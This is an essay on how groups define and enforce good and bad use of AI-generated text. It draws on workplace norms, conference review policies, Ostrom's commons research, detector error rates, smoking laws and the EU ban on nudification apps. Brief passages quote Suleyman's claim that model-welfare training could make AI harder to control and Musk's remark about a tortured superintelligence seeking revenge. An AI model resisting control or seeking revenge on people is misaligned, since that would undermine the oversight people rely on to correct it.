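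For Wylie, etiquette means remembering that even small decisions affect other people. Colleagues needn't agree on how to act, but when something upsets one of them, they should discuss it and find a way to do less harm next time. This would suit an office where one person welcomes AI summaries and another hates them, but it gives little guidance to someone deciding alone whether to send a message to a stranger. The essay also advertises a paid workshop on AI etiquette, although the argument doesn't depend on it.

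Honeycomb, which makes software for monitoring other software, has tried to write down its manners. Charity Majors (2026) writes in *Confessions of an Unrepentant Slop Snob* that this began because half the company was furious at getting twenty-page documents instead of five bullet points, while the other half was working faster with AI and was angry with colleagues who had not changed how they worked.

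Honeycomb's *AI Norms & Values, Part 3 of 3* (2026) sets one firm rule, that anyone sending an AI-generated document must first have read every word. Senders should also "address the envelope" by explaining what they are sending, why, and what they want back. It would be rude to spend five minutes generating code and expect a colleague to review it for two hours, but reasonable to say that it took five minutes and ask for a five-minute opinion.

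Whether AI belongs in a message depends on where its value lies. Honeycomb distinguishes four kinds:

- **Personal opinions**, such as birthday wishes, matter because a particular person thought or felt them. AI tends to destroy trust here unless the other person has welcomed it.
- **Professional opinions**, such as advice or a review, may use AI to arrange the sender's thoughts, but these must stay recognisably the sender's own.
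- **Written documents**, such as plans and meeting notes, matter for their ideas, whoever had them.
- **Software** is something that machines can partly check.

This scale explains the young developer's annoyance better than a ban on raw output does. The developer wanted a professional opinion and got a document. In such cases, Honeycomb advises ignoring the document and politely asking again for what you wanted.

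Honeycomb also expects people to "cheerfully disclose" how they made something when a colleague asks, and promises that nobody will get into trouble for asking. This is hard to guarantee, because an employee who suspects that a chatbot wrote their performance review has to ask the person who decides their pay. Honeycomb acknowledges the difficulty by giving managers extra responsibility. The norms date from September 2026, and the company has published no evidence yet on whether they have reduced the anger.

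### Who pays for good manners

Manners about AI text can penalise people who have good reasons to use it. Claessens suggested that couples who don't share a native language might reasonably use AI to communicate, and that it could help people with dyslexia. Recipients seem to make allowances when they know the reason. Zhu and Molnar cite an experiment by Ella Glikson and Omri Asscher in which people were less willing to forgive someone who had used AI to write an apology, but the effect was weaker if AI had only translated the apology or corrected its grammar.

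Readers usually don't know how the sender used AI, so they judge by style. In the Microsoft survey, 76 people said they took stock phrases or formatting as signs that nobody had reviewed the text. Majors admits that she now closes any blog post that sounds like AI and looks down on its author. Such a reader will treat someone who asked an LLM to correct their English the same as someone who sent a page they never read. Honeycomb suggests that a manager who writes in a second language could tell staff about using Claude to polish messages. That works among colleagues, but a person with dyslexia may not want to explain it to everyone they email. Judging by style also rewards people for disguising AI text. *The Fabricated Front* describes workers who add deliberate errors to make it look human.

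Some rules may also protect status more than they prevent harm. In *Time for Some Ground Rules for AI and Writing* (2026), Richard Tofel compares AI to the editors and ghostwriters whose help writers have long accepted. He mentions a Harvard professor who broke the Financial Times' rules by using AI to condense his own work, and asks whether such a rule makes sense. An executive with an assistant can send a gracious letter that somebody else wrote, while a person without one may have only an LLM to help. But in Zhu and Molnar's sample, people with household incomes above $100,000 used AI for messages more often than those below $50,000, on 2.8 days in a fortnight compared with 1.9.

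Disapproval may also fade as AI becomes ordinary. Fifty of the Microsoft respondents saw no need for special disclosure or thought the real lapse was failing to use AI. Attitudes toward personal messages may change more slowly, since Hass found as much guilt among people who had used AI as among those who hadn't. Zhu and Molnar point out that a handwritten apology is still more convincing than a text message, even though texting is normal.

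Familiarity with AI doesn't make a padded document quicker to read. The recipient could have another LLM summarise it, but the summary may be wrong. One Microsoft employee said that a co-worker had used an LLM to summarise a document the employee had written, then asked the employee whether the summary was correct.

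## How the cases define good and bad use

The co-worker who asked a Microsoft employee whether an LLM's summary was correct had probably read the summary first. If so, the question was allowed under Honeycomb's rule that people must read every word of an AI document before sending it, but it would have broken a rule against making colleagues do your checking. Both rules are sensible, but they judge different parts of the sender's behavior, and this causes much of the disagreement about good and bad use of AI.

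### What a definition can attach to

The groups in these cases have attached their definitions to seven things:

- the tool, as when ICML's Policy A kept reviewers from using LLMs at all;
- the task, as when Wikipedia lets editors use an LLM to copyedit text but not to generate it;
- the amount, as when LLVM wants a label on work with a substantial amount of machine-generated material;
- responsibility, as when the American Bar Association holds lawyers to account for whatever they file, or Tao asks whether the authors of a proof could give an expert talk on it;
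- the cost to others, as when LLVM turns down contributions that take more work to review than they are worth;
- the purpose of the activity, as when a teacher forbids AI in a beginners' programming exercise but allows it for the graphs in an economics essay;
- the user's attitude, as when a judge punishes lawyers for bad faith, or co-workers think less of someone they presume to be lazy.

Many groups combine several of these. A duty to disclose AI use has to rely on the other kinds to establish which uses count, so it is not an eighth kind. Open-source projects mostly base disclosure on the amount of use ("significant" use), while the form that Micallef and Petrovska designed for students combines task and amount. The rule against deception in the market for commissioned drawings also doesn't establish which uses count. An artist who used an AI image as a pose reference has misled the buyer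 only if the buyer reasonably expected something else.

### Three examples

A reviewer whose first language isn't English writes an assessment of a paper and has an LLM polish it. A mathematician posts a proof he or she can't explain, which an LLM found and software has checked. A man has an LLM draft a condolence note to a friend's widow, reads it carefully, changes some phrases and adds a memory of his own.

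| What the definition attaches to | The polished review | The unexplained proof | The condolence note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Task | Good, if the rule allows polishing | Bad, if people must find their own proofs | Bad, if people must write their own drafts |
| Amount | Unclear, because many words changed but no judgements did | Bad | Unclear, because it depends on how much of the draft is left |
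| Responsibility | Good | Bad, although the proof is correct | Good |
| Cost to others | Good, because it is easier to read | Bad, if others must work out what it means | Good, because it takes a minute to read |
| Purpose | Good, because the authors get an expert's judgement | Disputed | Probably bad, because the widow wants a friend's own thoughts |
| Attitude | Good | Depends on whether the mathematician admits it | Depends on why he used an LLM |

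Only a ban on the tool gives the same answer in every case, but under a ban, a reviewer who did exactly what the paper's authors needed would be in the wrong.

Open-source projects most often judge AI use by responsibility, and this standard works well for the review. But the condolence note is also acceptable under it, since the sender has read and can stand by every word. The widow may still be hurt if she finds out, because accuracy wasn't what she wanted from the note.

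In the case of the proof, taking responsibility could mean vouching that the theorem is true or being able to explain why it is true. The mathematician can vouch for it, because software has checked every step, but can't explain it. Before LLMs, people didn't have to decide which of these they expected.

The amount of AI text in a note is a poor guide to what the widow cares about. Suppose one friend rewrites 60 words of an LLM's 100-word draft but keeps its sentiments, while another keeps 90 words and uses the other ten for something her husband once said to him. The second note contains more than twice as much AI text, but she would probably prefer it.

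### Four tests of a definition

People should be able to apply a useful definition of good and bad use before they act, and observers who know the facts should agree on the verdict. The definition should also follow the reason for the rule and still make sense when AI improves.

Bans on a tool or task do best on the first test. A reviewer knows before opening an LLM whether Policy A allows it, whereas people have to guess what a word like "substantial" covers. People can estimate the burden on others, but they often guess too low because they don't know how much time the recipient needs. They presumably know their own attitude, although Schneider argues for taboos on the grounds that people deceive themselves about it.

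People can agree about what a tool ban means and still be unable to tell who broke it, as the bets over disputed drawings show. A standard based on responsibility is easier to apply, because a maintainer or examiner can question the author without first proving how they made the work. Purpose and attitude are harder to use as standards, since two mathematicians may know everything about how a proof came about and still disagree about what proofs are for.

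Rules based on purpose do best on the third test, almost by definition. A ban on the tool matches the reason for the rule only if people object to the tool itself, as some Debian developers do on ethical grounds, or value human authorship for its own sake, as some Wikipedia editors do. If people just want accurate articles or working code, a ban also forbids a lot of harmless use.

As AI improves, bans on AI tools become harder to justify on grounds of quality. They also become harder to follow as software companies build LLMs into ordinary products, because people can't easily tell whether they have used one. Lists of permitted tasks last a little longer but need regular revision. Rules that hold a person responsible for the work should outlast both, but if AI eventually checks work better than people do, a human reviewer may take the blame for mistakes without catching many of them.

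No definition passes all four tests, but a group can use one definition to choose another. A teacher can decide what an exercise is for and then give students a simple list of what they may do, as the AI Assessment Scale encourages. Students can apply the list without agreeing on the purpose of education, and the teacher can change it when the exercise changes.

### Deciding beforehand or afterwards

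A group also has to choose whether to settle the details before people act, with a rule such as ICML's, or afterwards, with a standard such as ICLR's. *Rules Versus Standards*, by the Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow (1992), compares the costs of the two approaches.

A rule takes a lot of work to write, because somebody has to work out the right answer in advance, but it is then easy to apply. A standard is easier to write but harder to apply, because each person has to guess what it requires and each judge has to work out the answer again. Rules therefore suit behaviour that is common and much the same every time, while standards suit rare or varied behaviour.

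Suppose an online community needs 200 hours to agree on a rule about LLMs. Moderators then spend half an hour on each dispute, compared with an hour under a standard, so the rule makes up for those 200 hours after 400 disputes. With 50 disputes a month, that takes eight months. If AI changes so much that the rule needs replacing after four months, the community will have spent 300 hours on the rule and its 200 disputes, when a standard would have taken 200. But if 1,000 members each lose six minutes wondering what the standard allows, the standard takes 300 hours too. A community with more members or more disputes would save time with a rule, even one that lasts only four months.

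Some AI rules have not lasted long. Wikipedia's two-sentence guideline lasted about four months, and the Linux kernel dropped its "Assisted-by" tag within a year. This is a reason to prefer standards to rules, especially for small groups. A conference with thousands of reviewers can more easily write a new rule every year, as ICML did.

Rules about people's conduct go out of date more slowly than rules about tools. "Open every case you cite" is a rule in Kaplow's sense, because a lawyer knows beforehand exactly what it requires. It doesn't mention AI, so it won't need revision when the next model comes out. A group can also make a standard easier to apply by publishing its decisions with reasons. If ICLR's area chairs did this, the next reviewer could look up a similar case instead of guessing.

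Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, separates the question of how finely a law distinguishes between kinds of behaviour from the question of when its content is decided. ICML's Policy B drew much finer distinctions than Policy A, and many reviewers still broke it. Each extra distinction may bring a rule closer to its purpose, but it also gives people more to learn and remember.

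### Why one list doesn't fit every setting

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed the theory of contextual integrity to explain why people object to some uses of their information and accept others. In *Privacy in Context* (2010), she argues that each social setting has norms about who may share what information about whom, with whom, and on what terms. A patient expects a doctor to send test results to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. The results are equally sensitive in both cases, so sensitivity does not explain the difference.

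The theory applies to AI note-takers. Colleagues in a meeting hear the same words as before, but a software company now receives them too, possibly on terms that nobody in the room agreed to. Nissenbaum allows for norms to change. When a new technology disturbs them, she asks whether the new flow of information serves the purposes and values of the setting better than the old one did.

Her theory is about information, but similar reasoning works for authorship. A paragraph written by an LLM can be welcome in a product manual but hurtful in a condolence note. *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms* (2025), by Reinecke, Earp and colleagues, describes earlier research in which Americans rated what different relationships should involve. They thought it worse to neglect someone's emotional needs in relationships where they expected care, such as friendship,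 and worse to refuse a reasonable order where they expected hierarchy, as between boss and employee. These expectations predicted moral judgements better than how close the two people were. A friend who sends an AI-drafted condolence note might be neglecting the recipient's emotional needs, while a boss who sends an AI-drafted reminder about holiday dates is not.

AI text can follow a group's norms and still be wrong for the setting. In *Follow the Rules (or Not)*, Mittal, Kasson and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 answer requests for help from Reddit forums on recovery from opioid use. Another LLM judged that about 60 per cent of the answers offered reassurance, as the forums' norms encourage, and that 35 per cent broke a norm against telling people what to do. Newer models may do better than GPT-4. But members also expect helpers to share what they have lived through, and an LLM has no experience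 of recovery, so one that followed the norms more closely would only invent a more convincing story.

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre offers a different reason in *After Virtue* (1981). He imagines an adult teaching chess to a child who has no interest in the game. The adult gives the child sweets for playing, and more for winning. As long as the child wants only sweets, they have every reason to cheat if they can get away with it. Later the child may come to value things that only games like chess can give, such as a certain kind of analytical skill. Cheating would then defeat the child's own purpose. MacIntyre calls such things goods internal to a practice, and distinguishes them from external goods such as money and status, which people can get in many other ways.

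LLMs make it much easier to get external goods without the internal ones. A student can get the mark without learning the skill, and a mathematician can get the paper without understanding the mathematics. The distinction also explains why some uses bother nobody. MacIntyre thinks architecture is a practice but bricklaying is not. Filling in an expense claim is surely not one either, so a worker who has an LLM do it correctly misses no internal goods.

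But people in a practice may disagree about its internal goods. Juhász and Tao both value understanding, but Juhász is much more willing to welcome a proof that no one yet understands. People outside the practice matter too. A client wants a brief that wins the case, and may not care whether writing it made the lawyer wiser.

### Disagreement within one community

Even people who share a setting disagree about which uses of AI are good or bad. For *Okay, I've Actually Softened My Take on This* (2026), Mahinpei, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues interviewed 20 users of Mastodon and Bluesky between June and August. These social networks spread control among many people instead of leaving it to one company. Mastodon, for instance, consists of independent servers that set their own rules. Participants gave their reactions to seven uses of AI, such as writing a post from bullet points, correcting its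 grammar or summarising a feed.

Hardly anyone was simply for or against AI. One person was happy for an LLM to shorten an announcement but not a heartfelt personal post. Some found AI more acceptable for translation or for describing images to people who can't see them, because these uses let more people take part.

People also gave different reasons for objecting to the same use. One person wouldn't make AI pictures because companies had trained the models on artists' work. Another saw little need for the pictures but mainly wanted people to disclose them. A third wanted both disclosure and a reason good enough to justify the energy used to make them.

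Some of these concerns fall outside the seven types. Participants cared about who ran the AI and who had decided to introduce it. One preferred a small LLM on local hardware to a service such as ChatGPT, which would send private messages to an outside company. Another liked the idea of telling an AI what to show in a feed, but liked it less if someone with a profit motive controlled the AI. Most of the other cases involve groups writing rules for users, who can choose how to use a tool but often can't choose who built it or why it appeared in their software.

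Early in 2026, Bluesky's developers released Attie, an LLM tool for making custom feeds, and it soon became the second-most-blocked account on the network. News reports attributed this to an anti-AI user base. Mahinpei and colleagues point out that people could have objected to the company behind the model, to how the tool used their data, or to using an LLM for something they could already do. The difference matters to developers facing a backlash because they could fix how the tool uses data without addressing objections to the company.

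Several participants changed or clarified their views during the interview. One began with "AI bad!" and then thought of uses they liked. A community that asks members only whether they support AI may get answers that members would revise after considering concrete examples. The sample was small, and the interviews can't show whether anybody later behaved differently. The scenarios also mostly varied what the AI was for, which may have steered people towards conditional answers.

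### Uses that are wrong everywhere

The best reply to all this is that some uses of AI are wrong in every setting. The "Universal Usage Standards" in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* apply to all users of the company's models. They forbid, among other things, making sexual images of children, designing biological weapons, and creating intimate images of people without their consent. An online community might approve of such intimate images, but its approval is irrelevant because the person pictured never joined it.

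The reply is correct, and both philosophers can accept it. Nissenbaum allows wider moral and political values to override a setting's norms, and MacIntyre concedes that some practices may be evil. But a list of such acts would settle few of the disputes in these cases, which are mostly about what people owe those they work, study or talk with.

A universal list also depends partly on local norms. Anthropic forbids users to submit AI-assisted work "without proper permission or attribution", and what is proper depends on the teacher or editor who receives it. It allows users to look for security holes in a computer system only with the owner's authorisation. Anthropic may also agree on different restrictions with certain government customers.

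### Cruelty to a model

One of Anthropic's universal standards protects its AI models, which may not be capable of suffering harm. Since 12 November 2026, the policy has forbidden users to "engage in sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models." Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced the change on 8 October. According to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026), the company said the ban covers only extreme cases of repeated cruelty with no discernible purpose. It exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction and the testing of models.

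*Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (Sood, 2026) reports that the policy is enforced mainly by Claude ending the conversation. The policy also gives Anthropic a general power to suspend people who violate it.

The clause's definition combines attitude with purpose. Most people could tell beforehand that hours of pointless insults would break it, and observers would probably agree on the extreme cases. But nobody can say whether the clause fits the harm without knowing whether there is any harm. Anthropic says it isn't sure whether Claude is a moral patient (a being whose interests matter morally), but considers the question serious enough to justify caution.

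Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, rejects this. In *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026), he argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer, and that training them to think they might be conscious would make them much harder to control. In December, EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (2026) reported that he would oppose comparable protections at Microsoft as long as he held his position.

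If he is right about consciousness, the clause protects nobody. His argument about control is weaker against the clause, because his essay attacked how Anthropic trains Claude and he wrote it three weeks before the company announced the clause. A company could forbid users to be cruel to its model without teaching the model anything about its own welfare. Caution is also easier to justify for this rule than for most, since people lose very little when pointless cruelty is forbidden.

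People can support the rule for other reasons. Ross (2026), in *Should Students Be Polite to AI?*, believes habits students practise on chatbots can carry over to how they treat people, though he offers no direct evidence. He also worries that punishing students for abusing a chatbot would teach them to equate it with a person. He quotes Elon Musk, whose reason is that a tortured superintelligence might want revenge.

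These reasons would put the boundary in different places. Abusing a simple program that plainly feels nothing is harmless if the problem is the model's suffering, but it may be just as bad as abusing the model if the problem is the user's habits. In that second case, the exemption for dark fiction also needs a better defence. Anthropic can enforce the extreme cases without choosing between these reasons, but it will need one to decide the less obvious cases.

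### Why good use is harder to find in the rules

Most of these groups describe bad use in more detail than good use. They usually wrote their rules after people complained about uses they wanted stopped. A group also needs to define bad use before it can fairly punish anyone, and it has no equally urgent need to define good use.

In many fields, good use of AI is simply good work. The American Bar Association doesn't need to describe an excellent AI-assisted brief, because judges already know what an excellent brief looks like. A group may also hesitate to recommend AI because a recommendation can turn into a demand. Some Microsoft employees already consider it a lapse not to use AI. Where people hide their AI use, others can't see the good examples.

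The lack of a positive definition leaves people without much help. Whittle, in *What does Responsible AI really mean?*, complains that company policies on responsible AI discuss ethics and values but don't tell someone how to use AI for the document on their desk. He sorts use into four categories:

- "Surrender" means accepting the AI's answer without checking it.
- "Verify" means checking the answer but leaving most of the work to the AI.
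- "Partner" means bringing your own ideas, challenging the AI's approach as well as its facts, and improving the result together.
- "Reject" means discarding the output and doing the work yourself.

Whittle recommends being a partner most of the time, though he thinks surrender is fine for a simple question, such as who stars in a film. His example of a reference letter shows why checking a draft may not be enough. A busy person gives an AI a few points about a former colleague, agrees with the draft and sends it. Everything in the letter is true, but the recipient assumes it reflects the writer's considered judgement. A partner would have thought through the colleague's strengths and weaknesses before asking for a draft.

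People can apply this definition beforehand, and it doesn't depend on how good the AI is. But others can't see which category somebody was in, and Whittle admits that his suggestion of asking the AI to review your past conversations gives only a rough idea. Partnership also isn't enough for the three examples. The mathematician could have worked with the LLM for weeks and still not have understood the last step, and the widow may not be comforted to learn her friend went through six drafts with a chatbot.

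Teachers can define good use by its results. A trial can test whether students who ask AI for explanations later do better when they work without it. If they do, asking for explanations is good use in that course. This definition follows the purpose of the activity and gives students something specific to do. It works less well where nobody can measure the result, as with the condolence note.

The users Mahinpei and colleagues interviewed suggest another positive definition, that using AI is good when it lets someone take part who otherwise couldn't. This definition fits the reviewer writing in a second language well, and it could excuse the condolence note if the sender has dyslexia or doesn't share the widow's language. But one participant wasn't sure that people who had been afraid to post until an LLM could expand their notes would still be posting in their own voice.

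## When norms hold and when they need law

Even a definition of bad use that everyone accepts doesn't make people follow it. Lawyers agree that nobody should cite a case that doesn't exist, yet lawyers have done so in several hundred American cases. Whether a norm holds also depends on the group, and five conditions seem to matter most:

- other people can see a breach;
- members expect to deal with one another again;
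- they agree on what the rule requires;
- penalties are credible, and start small and grow;
- the people whom the rule affects helped to write it.

The first three helped the ranchers of Shasta County keep order. The last two come from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how people share fisheries, forests and water. The table gives a rough judgement of each case.

| Group | Can others see a breach? | Do members meet again? | Do they agree on the rule? | Are penalties credible and graduated? | Did those affected help to write it? |
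|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML reviewers | Only careless ones | Rarely, and anonymously | No, so they got two policies | Credible, but severe from the start | Some answered surveys |
| Lawyers | Yes, because opponents look | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Partly, through their associations |
| Wikipedia editors | Sometimes | Regular editors do | Regular editors do | Graduated, but weak against new accounts | Regular editors did |
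| Open-source contributors | Poor work shows, but AI use may not | Some do | Often not | At some projects | Maintainers did, outsiders didn't |
| Students | Rarely | Yes | Often not | Uneven | Rarely |
| Mathematicians | Only under questioning | Yes | More on understanding than on disclosure | Weak, especially against companies | Partly |
| Commissioned artists | People dispute it | Not always | Only that deception is wrong | Severe, but easy to escape with a new account | The two sides negotiate, often unequally |
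| Co-workers | Rarely | Daily | No | Hard to foresee | Nobody wrote it |
| People exchanging messages | Rarely | Usually | No | Usually mild | Nobody wrote it |

Lawyers come closest to meeting all five conditions, yet some still cite invented cases in court filings. The conditions discourage people from breaking a rule on purpose, but they do much less to prevent mistakes by people who never formed the habit of checking.

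Co-workers meet few of the conditions, yet their disapproval affects behaviour. In Almog's study, freelancers followed good advice from an AI less often when an evaluator could see them doing it. Expecting disapproval is enough to influence people, even without an agreed rule. But without one, careful and careless users both face this pressure.

### Ostrom's fishers and farmers

Many economists expected people who share a fishery or a forest to ruin it, because each gains by taking more while all share the loss. The usual remedies were private ownership or government control. Ostrom, who shared the Nobel Prize in economics in 2009, collected cases in which the users instead made their own rules, some of which lasted for centuries. A reviewer's or maintainer's time resembles such a resource, since anyone can use it up by submitting more work.

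In her chapter of Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009), Ostrom writes that she spent weeks looking for specific rules that the successful groups shared. She found none, but she found eight more general features, which she called design principles. One is that most people affected by a rule can take part in changing it. They know local conditions better than a distant official does, and they are more likely to think a rule fair if they helped shape it.

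Ostrom's *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems* describes an experiment in Colombia that supports this. Villagers who depended on local forests played a game in which each decided how much time to spend harvesting a shared forest. In five villages, the players could talk face to face between rounds. In five others, the researchers limited harvesting time to the ideal level, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection each round and a penalty for exceeding the limit. The villagers with the limit harvested more than those who could talk.

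A review of more than 100 studies, which Ostrom cites in the same article, found that two-thirds supported her principles. Lasting arrangements had most of the features, unlike failed ones. People who already trust one another may find it easier to write rules together, so this doesn't prove that the features caused the success.

The AI cases only partly fit the principle of participation. ICML surveyed reviewers and let them state a preference between two policies, yet many broke the policy they were assigned. But answering a survey is a weak form of participation, and few people answered. Lawyers are a clearer exception. Those who face fines had no personal part in writing the federal rule on court filings, but the duty it imposes is among the best enforced in these cases because judges have the power and staff to enforce it.

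Wikipedia fits Ostrom's principle better, since the regular editors who wrote the LLM rule mostly accept it and newcomers often don't know about it. But another of her principles is that a group needs clear boundaries, so that members know who may use the resource, as a village usually knows who may fish. Wikipedia and many open-source projects invite strangers to contribute, so they can't limit contributors to people who helped write the rules.

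### When a breach pays

Ostrom also found that successful groups tended to start with small penalties and increase them for repeated or serious breaches. This puzzled her, because she had spent 15 years studying the police and knew the economic theory of crime. According to that theory, a breach pays if

benefit > chance of detection × penalty.

Suppose that an LLM saves a reviewer five hours, and that losing a paper as punishment would mean 100 hours of extra work. If the chance of detection is 2 per cent, the expected penalty is two hours, so cheating still saves time on average. It no longer does once the chance rises above 5 per cent. The organisers could instead leave the chance at 2 per cent and raise the penalty to more than 250 hours.

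By this reasoning, a warning with no penalty attached can't deter anyone. Ostrom argues that a small first penalty mainly conveys information. Offenders learn that somebody noticed, and that the others still trust them enough to ask for only a token. The penalty also reassures everyone else that people who break the rule get caught.

In the example, if the organisers warn a reviewer and then check that person's work closely enough to raise the chance of detection to 50 per cent, a second breach would save five hours but carry an expected loss of 50 hours. This only works if the reviewer comes back under the same name. In a group whose members can open new accounts, a mild first penalty may be the only one an offender ever receives.

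That may be why some of these groups punish first offences so heavily. ICML rejected papers after a single flagged review, contrary to Ostrom's principle, and its ban still restrained many reviewers. But the formula leaves out people who obey because they gave their word or think the rule is fair, as many ICML reviewers seem to have. Heavy penalties can weaken these motives. Ostrom cites research in which rules imposed from outside "crowded out" voluntary cooperation.

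### How many accusations are false?

The formula also assumes that only guilty people are punished. Suppose that 100 people in a group of 1,000 break a rule against using AI, and a test flags 90 per cent of them but also 5 per cent of the others. The test flags 90 rule-breakers (100 × 0.90) and 45 innocent people (900 × 0.05), so 45 of the 135 accusations, or one in three, are false.

The share depends heavily on how many people break the rule, even if the test stays the same:

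| Rule-breakers among 1,000 people | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of accusations that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 270 | 35 | 11% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 33% |
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 73% |

A test that was tolerable when many people broke the rule becomes unfair as the norm takes hold. A university that starts using a detector when cheating is common should trust its results less once most students have stopped cheating.

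If the group applies a second test with the same error rates to the 135 people, it will flag about 81 of the guilty and two of the innocent. The share of accusations that are false falls to about 3 per cent, but 19 of the 100 rule-breakers now escape. This assumes that the two tests' errors are unrelated. Two detectors based on style may both wrongly flag the same person's plain English, so asking the accused to explain their work would be a better second test. A community vote, like the ones on disputed drawings, has no known error rate.

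False accusations also weaken deterrence, because people who obey the rule risk the penalty too. If the penalty is 100 hours and a test catches 90 per cent of rule-breakers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of innocent people, a rule-breaker expects to lose 90 hours and an innocent person five, so obeying the rule saves 85. If the test catches 60 per cent of rule-breakers and wrongly flags 40 per cent of innocent people, obeying saves only 20. A larger penalty would widen this gap, but innocent people would bear much of the added punishment.

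### The case for starting with norms

Norms can form much faster than laws. Scientific publishers had rules about ChatGPT within months of its release. The people who make such rules also know the work, and can change a rule that works badly without waiting for a parliament. Ostrom's studies of irrigation in Nepal suggest how valuable local knowledge can be. Farmers who ran their own irrigation systems tended to grow more rice, share water more fairly and keep the systems in better repair than those who relied on government-run ones, even after researchers allowed for differences in the environment.

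Norms also govern private life, where law would do more harm than good. A widow may be right to resent an AI-written condolence note, but few people would want sending one to be illegal.

The political philosopher Rob Reich made a similar case for AI developers. In Stanford HAI's *Rob Reich* (2022), an interview, he argued that innovation was so far ahead of public policy that society had to rely on professional norms. His model was how biomedical researchers handled CRISPR, a gene-editing tool. They agreed not to use it on human embryos, and when one of them did, other scientists shunned him, conferences withdrew their invitations and no journal would publish him. Reich knew of almost nobody in AI who had faced similar penalties for building a harmful model.

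### The case for starting with law

Reich's example also supports the case for law, because the Chinese government eventually imprisoned the researcher. His colleagues could end his career among scientists but couldn't stop him from working for someone who didn't care what scientists thought. Norms have little effect on outsiders, and the success of mathematicians' appeals to AI companies depends on how much the companies want their approval.

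Norms also punish unevenly. They hurt people who care about their reputation but not those who don't, as Frank Ellis's neighbours discovered. At the Chinese technology company, women and older workers were penalised more than others for using AI. Courts can be unfair too, but a defendant at least learns the charge and can usually appeal, while a worker whose colleagues have quietly lost respect for them isn't told why and has no way to appeal.

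A company can promise to follow a voluntary norm and then not do it. Reich thinks a single company's code of conduct achieves little because the bad practices continue elsewhere. A law can bind all competitors, so that a company doesn't lose business by behaving well. But a law has little advantage over a voluntary promise unless it is enforced.

### Can a code of ethics change decisions?

A profession might hope to need little enforcement if its members know what is right. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, describes its code of ethics as a basis for ethical decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether the code affects such decisions in a study of 63 students and 105 professional developers.

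Participants imagined that they had joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them that its culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it rested on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then decided what to do in 11 situations, most of them based on dilemmas that developers had described online. The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the decisions, among either students or professionals.

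In some situations, nearly all students chose well even without the code, which left little room for improvement. When asked whether they would copy company data to a personal drive to work at home or stay late at the office, 27 of 29 students with the code and 32 of 34 without it chose to stay late. In other situations, the study was too small to detect a moderate effect. In a dilemma about collecting user data, 28 per cent of students with the code chose the first option, compared with 44 per cent of those without it, a difference that could have been due to chance.

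The comparison group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment tested what a detailed code adds to a general statement. It measured intentions, not conduct, and nobody faced a penalty. But many AI policies are similarly unenforced. An employer publishes them, staff read them once at most, and nobody checks whether they are followed. In Bicchieri's terms, people can learn from a code what an organisation approves of, but not whether their colleagues follow it.

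McNamara and colleagues did find better decisions among the 19 students who mentioned the scandal over Volkswagen's software, which made diesel cars pass emissions tests they should have failed. None of these students would have written software to evade a test, but some of the others would have. The researchers suggest that stories of real consequences may work better than a code of ethics. However, students who remember such a scandal may already care more about ethics, and years of publicity about *Mata v. Avianca* have not stopped lawyers from citing invented cases in court filings.

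### Smoking

Law and norms can work together, because a law can create a norm that then causes most of the change in behavior. *On Social Norms* (Nyborg and Rege, 2003) studies how this happened with smoking in Norway, where the government tightened its smoking law in 1988.

In one model of smoking norms, considerate smokers go outside, which is inconvenient but wins non-smokers' approval. How strongly non-smokers object depends on how used they are to other people's smoke. Suppose, with invented numbers, that going outside makes a smoker 3 points worse off. Non-smokers who breathe smoke at work all day object only mildly, which makes a smoker who stays inside 2 points worse off, so smokers stay inside. Then a law makes workplaces smoke-free. Non-smokers get used to clean air and object more strongly, so smoking inside now makes a smoker 4 points worse off. Smokers then go outside at a friend's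 house too, although the law doesn't apply there.

If parliament repealed the law, smokers would still go outside, because non-smokers would be used to clean air and would object. An earlier version of the study, *The Evolution of Considerate Smoking Behavior* (2000), states this explicitly. Both versions report evidence that norms in Norway changed after 1988, though other things were also turning people against smoking at the time.

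Nyborg later returned to the subject with colleagues in *Science*. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *From vicious to virtuous* (2016) summarises their argument that smoking bans in Norway, Sweden and Britain changed the norm almost overnight, with little formal enforcement. Greece's 2010 ban failed, and the researchers suggest that Greeks may not have expected it to make others disapprove of smoking indoors. A law of this kind works mainly by changing what people expect of one another, so it can fail if people assume others will ignore it.

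Smoking is also easy to notice. The researchers note that social approval has less influence on behaviour that others can't see, such as the misuse of antibiotics. The smoking example should therefore apply best to AI use that others can observe. A law requiring consent for AI note-takers might well lead people to ask for consent even in meetings the law didn't cover. A law against undisclosed AI text in private messages would probably have little effect, since recipients rarely suspect that AI was used.

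Sæbø and Lund, who analysed surveys of 7,792 Norwegians from 2011 and 2013, describe stigma against smokers as a likely unintended result of policies that made smoking seem abnormal. A law that turned people against careless AI use could similarly make life harder for those who use it carefully.

### The EU ban on nudification apps

"Nudification" apps use AI to turn a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude. Hardly anybody defends doing this without the person's consent, so groups don't need to debate whether it is bad use, but disapproval did not stop it. An EU ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

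The five conditions help explain why disapproval failed. Someone can make a picture alone and show it only to friends who don't object. The person in the picture may never learn who made it, and has no power over a developer in another country who profits from the app. Agreement that the act is wrong can't stop people from doing it if those who agree have no power over them.

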